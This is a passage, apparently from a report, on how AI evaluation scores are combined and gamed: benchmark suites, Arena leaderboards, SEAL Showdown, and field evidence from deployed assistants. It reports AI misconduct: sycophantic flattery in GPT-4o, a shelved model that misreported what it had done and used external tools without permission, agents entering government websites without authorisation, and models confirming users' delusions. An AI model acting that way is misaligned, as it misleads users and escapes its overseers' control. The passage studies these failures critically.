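Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because a large lead on one task counts no more than a narrow one. Under this rule, even finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is computationally hard for some suites, although the researchers could solve the problem exactly for both of these suites.

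However, a developer is more likely to cheat with a model already near the top than with the median model, because there is more to gain. For models near the top, the differences between scoring methods are smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could bring 0.98% of models to first place under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under majority vote, so majority vote was slightly more resistant here than mean win rate. The assumption of a perfect score also makes cheating look easier than it is, since training on leaked test questions may raise a score only partly and can harm other skills.

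Their analysis covers only fixed tasks. If the suite includes a judge model, a developer can raise the score without the test questions by training on preferences similar to the judge's, as DPO did for all three models in the example.

### How public indices combine the two

Stanford University's HELM project has used two of these rules. It began with mean win rate because its tests used different metrics, which are hard to average. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score in 2025 because mean win rate depended on which models were compared and was sensitive to small differences in scores. The change made HELM's ranking more stable but somewhat easier to manipulate.

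HELM Capabilities combines fixed-task tests with model-graded answers to real users' requests. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a log of changes to the project's software, lists MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA and IFEval among the tests added for it, along with WildBench, in which a judge model grades the answers. A plain mean gives WildBench the same weight as each of the other tests, but its influence also depends on how widely the judge's grades vary. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also ranks models by mean score, across seven tests, one of them graded by a model. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* records that the project ended active development and entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026.

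The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index with explicit weights. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the November 2026 version averages nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth 25% of the total. Pairwise comparisons are used in AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects weighted at 15%. Another 20% comes from two evaluations in which a judge model applies a list of criteria, and the remaining 65% comes from tests with known answers or automatic checks.

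AA-Briefcase combines preference and task results. Judge models compare two submissions on the quality of their analysis and, separately, of their presentation. A list of pass-or-fail criteria measures whether each submission did the task. To put these results on the same scale, the company turns the pass-or-fail results into artificial head-to-head matches and fits an Elo rating to all three kinds of result.

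To add this rating to percentages, the company converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

contribution = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

With a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as solving an extra 7.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test with a weight of 10%. If the range were 1,000 Elo points instead of 2,000, that lead would add twice as much. The fixed range is still better than standardising, because an Elo point keeps the same value on the index when new models arrive. The company also freezes each model's rating in the index when it adds the model, so later comparisons don't change its total. Raschka (2026), who copies these scores into a gallery of model designs, points out that later comparisons can change the rating shown on the model's page. A reader who recomputes the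 index from the published parts may therefore get a slightly different number.

The index also uses minimum standards within single tests. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, a model that breaks a rule gets no credit for the task, however many of the task's goals it achieves. A code change in FrontierCode 2.0 scores zero if it fails any essential check. But a model can still make up for those zeros elsewhere in the index. Gains can also offset losses within AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index and avoiding made-up answers 5%. A model whose rate of made-up answers rises by 20 points loses one point on the index, and a 10-point rise in accuracy restores it. Someone who cared mainly about honesty would probably not accept that exchange.

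The weights also change quickly. In June 2026, the evaluation with the highest weight, 20%, was GDPval-AA v2, a set of professional tasks on which judge models compare responses in pairs (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, it counted for 10% and AA-Briefcase for 15%, so a quarter of the index came from Elo ratings. In October, the company removed GDPval-AA, which reduced the share from Elo ratings to 15%. A model's total could therefore change between versions even if its behaviour stayed the same, so Raschka keeps totals from different versions apart.

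Artificial Analysis describes the index as a measure of intelligence and does not present it as a measure of alignment. It also acknowledges that one set of weights can't suit every purpose. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own selection of tests and weights.

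## What public preference leaderboards have shown

Visitors to a public preference leaderboard choose the prompts and pick the winners, whereas Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its index and their weights. The best known of these leaderboards is Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2023. It later became LMArena and then, in 2026, Arena. The company behind it sells evaluations to model developers, and Arena (2026) gave its valuation as $3.1 billion in October 2026.

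### Voters and scores on Arena

Anyone can vote, so the scores reflect the tastes of whoever visits. Arena's *FAQ* mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site by Singh, Nan and colleagues, describes an audience that leans towards developers and likes puzzles and maths problems. One published set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters, which rules out most work on long documents. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

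LMArena (2025) reported more than 3 million votes on over 400 models by May 2025. Arena's page for software and IT prompts showed 3,086,586 votes and 427 models on November 22, 2026. According to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, the company had counted 82 million votes in total by June 2026 and had more than 10 million visitors a month.

With so many votes, the margins of error are narrow, but the leading models' scores are even closer together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the weekly rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +8. Even with a true lead of two points, Claude Fable 5 would win only 50.3% of its comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6. The top ten models were within 15 points of each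 other, so the first would beat the tenth about 52% of the time, a much smaller difference than their ranks suggest.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They used comparisons they had collected on the live site in early 2025 to identify 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Developers could see their variants' scores privately, and Arena published scores only for models the developers released.

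Choosing the highest of several scores favours variants that scored well by luck. If ten variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high. The table converts this into Elo points. A model's score has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The last column uses 11 points, roughly the standard error for a small model that Singh and colleagues tested themselves.

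| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 6 | With a standard error of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in their detailed account. In its reply, Arena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the figure in the table, and said the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

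The estimates differ mainly because the variants in the simulation could differ in true strength. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, objects that this mixes luck with real differences between models. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of τ and each score has a standard error of σ, the best of ten will on average score above the group's mean by

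1.54 × √(τ² + σ²)

and the share of that lead that is real is τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). With τ at 20 points and σ at 6, the winner leads by about 32 points, and nearly 30 of them are real.

Arena considers the real part harmless because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if "best" means the model Arena's visitors like most. But for a claim about alignment, the real part is the bigger concern because new votes don't remove it. If the 27 variants differ in how warmly they flatter users or how they format answers, the developer will tend to release the one visitors like most, and that variant will keep its higher score.

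Singh and colleagues also tried the procedure on the live site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. The 17-point gap is indeed only about 1.1 times its standard error, but the experiment was meant to show how much chance alone can change a model's position. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

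### Access to Arena's data

Developers receive prompts as well as scores from the site, and those whose models appear more often receive more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena objected to the paper's figure of about 9% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this difference arises because the 9% covered only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to nearly 39%.

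Arena data are useful for training partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage of training on Arena data, they fine-tuned three versions of a 7B Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying only the share from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare each version's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

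| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The widely quoted 112% gain is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 26 percentage points. Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's rankings, but a correlation across models does not show that training will raise both scores equally.

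They interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned what raters preferred in one test rather than improved in general. But a model could become much more helpful in conversation without scoring any higher on MMLU. A second preference test, with prompts from a different group of users, would have distinguished the two explanations better.

Singh and colleagues' audit also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts while other models are judged on new ones. In a simulation with four models, the researchers retired one just as the prompts shifted towards a different task, and the final ranking changed completely. They designed the example to make the problem visible, so it doesn't measure how far off Arena's real rankings were.

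### Llama 4 and later changes to the rules

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one Meta released for download, ranked near the top of the LMArena leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version, which ranked much lower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast, also quoted by Willison, that the released model had "no tuning for that at all".

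On Arena's list for software and IT prompts in November 2026, the released Maverick ranked 255th of 427, two places below a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Its low rank partly reflects the many newer models, but that version of GPT-4o was almost a year older than Maverick. The experimental and released versions of Maverick may have differed in several ways, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of tuning for preferences. The gap was still large enough to make the experimental model's rank nearly useless to anyone deciding whether to download Maverick.

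Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in force from April 30, 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. Scores from votes cast before release stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which addresses the part of the selection effect that is due to chance. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

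The policy still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Unless Arena publishes every score, readers can't tell whether a developer chose a high-scoring model from two candidates or from 30.

### Near-ties and large gaps

A few votes can decide which model comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast method for finding the votes that most affect a Bradley–Terry ranking. Removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes, chosen with this method, changed the top model.

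A few votes can change which model ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. Suppose a leaderboard has 100,000 votes, 1,000 of which compare its top two models, A and B. A won 501 of these comparisons and B won 499. If only these comparisons determined their order, deleting three of A's wins, or 0.003% of all votes, would put B ahead. Adding three votes for B would do the same. If A had won 700 times, B would lead only after 401 deletions.

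The result of Huang and colleagues is therefore a warning about near-ties, where the confidence intervals should already have made readers cautious. The order of near-tied models may depend on a handful of votes, which someone could have cast carelessly or planted. But the researchers deliberately removed the most influential votes, and losing the same number at random would rarely matter, so their result doesn't mean that the whole leaderboard is arbitrary. A lead of 100 points, or a win rate of 64%, won't disappear with a few votes. However, even a large and stable lead may partly reflect general capability, which correlates with Arena scores.

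MT-Bench rankings were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-Bench used expert judges and carefully constructed prompts. But a wider gap between the top models would also make a ranking more robust, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of the votes. Rankings from human crowds and from judge models did not differ systematically in sensitivity.

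### Adjusting for style

Several leaderboards now adjust for style, much as AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for length. They add differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

log-odds that a rater prefers A = a − b + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in formatting) + …

The regression estimates the strengths and the γ values together from all the votes. The leaderboard reports only the strengths, which predict how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's answers are usually 1,000 tokens longer. If the regression estimates that 1,000 extra tokens add 0.40 to the log-odds, the adjusted scores of A and B will be almost equal.

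According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers on the Showdown leaderboard that were 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won only 20% of comparisons, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time together moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

This adjustment, too, can discount length that users rightly value, as when one answer includes a necessary warning that the other left out. Formatting can also be useful, since numbered steps make instructions easier to follow.

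Users of Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associated the delay with careful thought, but acknowledges that its regression may have missed another cause. Models that reason at length before answering take longer, and if the reasoning improves their answers, adjusting for loading time underrates these models. When loading time was the only adjustment, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh.

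Scores adjusted for length and formatting still include any effect of flattery or false confidence. Developers learn most by comparing the adjusted and unadjusted results. If a new model beats its predecessor on both, length and formatting are unlikely to explain the gain. If the lead vanishes after adjustment, raters would need to check whether the extra length was useful.

In July 2026, Arena took a different approach with an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy. It argued that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, since clear communication matters in conversation, and that the real worry is attractive writing that hides errors. It therefore looks for the errors. A program picks out claims that a web search can verify, and search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. The answer with the higher average wins a "factuality" comparison, and a wider margin counts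 as a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the fact checks

with the weight w set to 25% by default.

Arena checked about 1.3 million claims from 130,000 conversational comparisons and estimated that 87% were true. Accuracy and human preference had only a weak positive correlation across models, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased. These results come from a far larger and more natural set of prompts than the earlier experiments, and they support the finding that raters miss factual errors. However, an answer that makes no claims can't lose the factual comparison, so the accuracy score on its own favours answers that say little, and Arena relies on the votes to correct for this.

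### SEAL Showdown's different voters and prompts

SEAL Showdown collects votes from registered users of Scale AI's chat application. The application occasionally interrupts a conversation and offers to show answers from the current model and another model, with both names hidden. Users can decline before they see either answer. Each verified person may have only one account, and people who made fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few heavy users can't dominate the results.

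Like Arena's visitors, these users are not a representative sample of the public. Their median age was 31, and 88.6% had a college degree. But because the comparisons arise during ordinary use, most prompts were everyday questions, chat and writing requests. Coding made up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%. Scale AI also promised not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, or similar data less than 60 days old, which should make it harder to train models specifically to rank well.

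All 13 models on Showdown's first leaderboard also appear, in the same or nearly the same version, on Arena's November 2026 list for software and IT prompts, but the rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.45. Part of the reason can be seen in the results for the three Claude models that appear both with and without extended reasoning. The table gives each version's place among the 13.

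| Model | Showdown, without reasoning | Showdown, with reasoning | Arena software, without reasoning | Arena software, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

Reasoning lowered all three models on Showdown and raised all three on Arena's software list. The adjustment for loading time accounts for some of this, but even without it, reasoning brought no advantage on Showdown. The prompts probably matter more, since Scale AI found that the reasoning versions won more often on difficult prompts, which were too rare on Showdown to affect the overall ranking. A developer could therefore use real votes to report either that people prefer Claude with extended reasoning or that they prefer it without.

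## Evidence from assistants in use

Leaderboard voters judge an answer soon after reading it, even on Showdown, where the comparison interrupts an ordinary conversation. The developer of a deployed assistant can observe how people use it for their own purposes, sometimes over months. Much of this evidence still consists of preferences. For example, ChatGPT and Claude let users rate a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its model to a randomly chosen group of users, keeps the rest on the old version, and compares how the two groups rate and use the assistant.

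### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after a favourable A/B test, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) frankly describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been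 limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *v* and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

0.7 × (1 − v) + 0.9 × v > 1.0 × (1 − v) + 0.2 × v

This is true whenever *v* is above 0.3. If *v* starts at 0.15, each of two changes that add 0.1 is harmless alone, but together they raise *v* to 0.35 and training starts to reward flattery.

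OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not demonstrate it. OpenAI described it as an early assessment, and its account includes no results from a version trained without the thumbs signal.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts, generally looked good across mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to the model reported that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its checks before deployment did not include a test for sycophancy.

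OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against good numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

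### Why two favourable results gave no protection

The offline evaluations and the A/B test agreed, but this was weak confirmation because both could miss sycophancy. The offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch it. The A/B test exposed users to sycophantic answers but measured whether users liked them. It also relied partly on thumbs ratings, which training had just begun to reward, so a good result may have confirmed only that the training worked.

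Agreement between two tests is evidence against a fault only if the fault would have made at least one of them likely to fail. Suppose that one update in ten is too sycophantic. A model passes the offline evaluations 90% of the time whether it is sycophantic or not. It passes the A/B test 90% of the time if it is sycophantic and 80% of the time if it isn't, because people enjoy agreement. If the two results are otherwise independent, then

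odds of sycophancy after two passes = (1 ÷ 9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 0.125

This corresponds to a probability of about 11%, slightly higher than before the tests. If we add a crude sycophancy test that a sycophantic model passes 30% of the time and any other model passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to 4%, so a mediocre test of the right behaviour is more informative here than any number of good tests of something else.

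Having staff talk to the model was the only check that pointed towards a problem. But this is one case, and it is well known because the release went wrong. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI's account includes no record of how often this happens.

OpenAI responded by changing its release rules. Until then, it had used its evaluations of hallucination (made-up content) and deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases directly. It now committed to blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its pre-deployment checks, and planned an opt-in trial phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. OpenAI was replacing an aggregation rule that let user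 approval outweigh doubts about behaviour with one that sets minimum standards.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the new approach. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company did so because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. But Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that the model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help.

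Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes a statement in which Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

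The remark about persistence shows why an average would have been a poor guide. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also be more likely to bypass an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. Persistence can therefore raise a task score and lower an alignment score.

Outsiders can't tell from Jain's statements how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results. Test scores may not have been the only reason for the decision. NPR reported that a week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected to a private company making it.

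If a developer releases only models that pass a test, it collects no field data on the models that fail. Its field data can therefore reveal faults that the test missed, but cannot show whether the test rejected a model that would have been safe with users.

### Possible loss of independent judgement in Claude conversations

Some faults appear only over a long conversation, and users may not complain about them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers were from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group.

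They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers instead measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient's choices, which is great but may be used entirely for the patient's good.

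The study classified conversations automatically. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that were not relevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
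|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare enough that an ordinary evaluation would probably miss them. A random sample of 500 prompts from these conversations would have a 32% chance of including at least one severe case of the most common kind, and an 8% chance for the least common. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

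The risk also varies by topic, which an overall rate does not show. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. Conversations in which this problem rarely arises would dominate an A/B test that averages over all users.

The cases also differ from typical test items. In the most common pattern of distorted belief, a user looked for confirmation, the model gave it, and the user built on the reply, often over dozens of exchanges. Some users came to see technical glitches and chance encounters as proof of a conspiracy against them, while the model answered with words like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, the model wrote a user's romantic messages word for word and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. A benchmark that scores single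 answers would not capture how such conversations develop. Sycophancy was the most common way the model could distort beliefs, but Anthropic argues that reducing it would not be enough, because users often chose to let the model judge for them.

The classifiers made errors, which matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. If Opus 4.5 wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,600 as severely distorting beliefs, those mistakes would account for half of the reported rate. The classifiers probably also missed some severe cases, because the first filter lost slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people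 had not rated severe. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. The figures are more useful for showing that such conversations happen, and on which subjects, than for comparing 1 in 1,300 with 1 in 2,100.

Besides potential harm, the researchers looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the model had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements. They think these rates are probably a lower bound, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. That is a reasonable guess, but false alarms by the classifier could also have made the rates too high.

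### How users rated these conversations

To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across the whole sample.

| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up share when moderate or severe potential was present | Thumbs-up share when there were signs that it had occurred |
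|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Users tended to approve of conversations that could weaken their judgement. This held across topics, so more generous ratings of personal conversations cannot alone explain it. When users appeared to have acted on the model's guidance and regretted it, approval fell well below the baseline. But users who had adopted false beliefs continued to rate the conversations favourably.

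Part of the contrast in the last column comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They treated expressions of regret as one of the main signs that a value judgement or an action had been distorted, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They would often not have counted someone who sent a message written by the model and was happy with the result. The low ratings therefore don't show that people who follow Claude's advice usually come to regret it.

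The exception for false beliefs is more informative for anyone who relies on ratings. Unlike someone who regrets a message, a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory doesn't know that anything went wrong. Asking for ratings later, or giving long-term satisfaction more weight, as OpenAI proposed, could therefore catch harms that people regret but still miss false beliefs, because detecting those requires someone to check whether the beliefs are true.

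Feedback is also voluntary, which can skew the ratings. Suppose users are satisfied with 70% of personal conversations and 70% of other conversations. In other conversations, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, so the thumbs-up share is 70%. In personal conversations, satisfied users are twice as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones, perhaps out of gratitude. The thumbs-up share is then 82%, even though users are no more satisfied with them. The same could happen within a subject if the conversations with more potential for harm are also the more emotional ones. Users also rated whole conversations, so the data can't show whether they would have preferred a more independent reply at the point where the model gave way.

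Sharma and colleagues tested that more directly with a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N of the answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that score well. The share of harmful answers changed little as N grew, whereas it would have risen or fallen if the preference model had consistently favoured or penalised such behaviour.

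This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, thus rewarded the behaviour less than raw thumbs ratings would suggest. But it did not penalise the behaviour either, so training a model on its scores would probably leave the problem unchanged. The prompts were artificial, and Claude models wrote them, answered them and graded the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary use.

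### What a comparison group would settle

Field evidence can reveal a serious fault without a comparison group. OpenAI could tell from GPT-4o's replies alone that they were sycophantic. A comparison group is needed to tell whether a particular change made an assistant better or worse.

In the sample of rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was spread over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Improvements in the models could also have raised the share. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 30 with such potential and 400 others in which users complain about simple errors. If better models halve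 the complaints and nothing else changes, the share with potential rises from 3% to 3.75%. A rising share in the ratings therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that its newer models are less sycophantic.

An A/B test would deal with these alternatives, because it assigns people to versions at random. Its weakness in April 2025 was that it measured mostly immediate outcomes. Sharma and colleagues measured outcomes closer to what matters, but without random assignment. Anthropic suggests that future research include user interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomised trials. A developer could combine these methods by randomly assigning users to two versions and asking them weeks later what they had done with the advice and whether they still thought it was right. For questions of fact, someone else would have to check whether the users' resulting beliefs were correct.

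Such a trial would have to be large if it counted severe cases. A developer would need about 61,000 conversations with each version, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in severe cases from 1 in 1,300 conversations to 1 in 2,600 at the usual 5% significance level. That is far more than in the laboratory studies of sycophancy, but feasible for a company with millions of users. The trial would still compare the two versions only with each other, unless it also included a group that decided alone, as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did.

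## Reviews of how benchmarks are built and reported

Most of the evidence so far comes from particular models, raters and tests, so it can't show how common a weakness is. Reviewers investigate this by reading many benchmark papers and asking the same questions about each.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

The most detailed of these reviews is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then removed papers whose abstracts did not describe a new benchmark for text or images. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, one expert answered a fixed list of questions about what the designers wanted to measure, where they got the tasks, how they scored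 answers and what they concluded.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test measures that quality | 53.4% |
| Compares results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Picks at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
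| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

A definition is of limited use if other researchers would define the same quality differently. The experts considered 47.8% of the definitions that papers gave to be contested. Bean and colleagues write that alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the collection (about 36 papers), often have this problem, and they give "harmlessness" as the example. A developer can't solve it by finding a better test, because someone has to decide which behaviour counts as harmless.

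How designers choose a benchmark's items also affects what a score means. In 12.3% of papers, designers relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are easy to obtain. In 27.0% they relied on it partly, though it is unclear whether this figure includes the 12.3%. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for instance, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them is weak evidence of ability to do harder sums.

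The experts judged the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18, so they did not find that benchmark designers routinely overclaimed. Most overclaiming may happen later, when a developer cites a score as evidence for something broader than the designers tested, but the review did not cover developers' announcements.

Some of these percentages are rough. When two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers, they agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined the quality it measured. That is less than the roughly 66% agreement expected if each had said yes to a random 78% of papers. Agreement on how designers had sampled their tasks was also low. Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for the use of statistics, although that should be easier to judge because coders can check whether a paper has error bars.

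### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into advice for benchmark designers:

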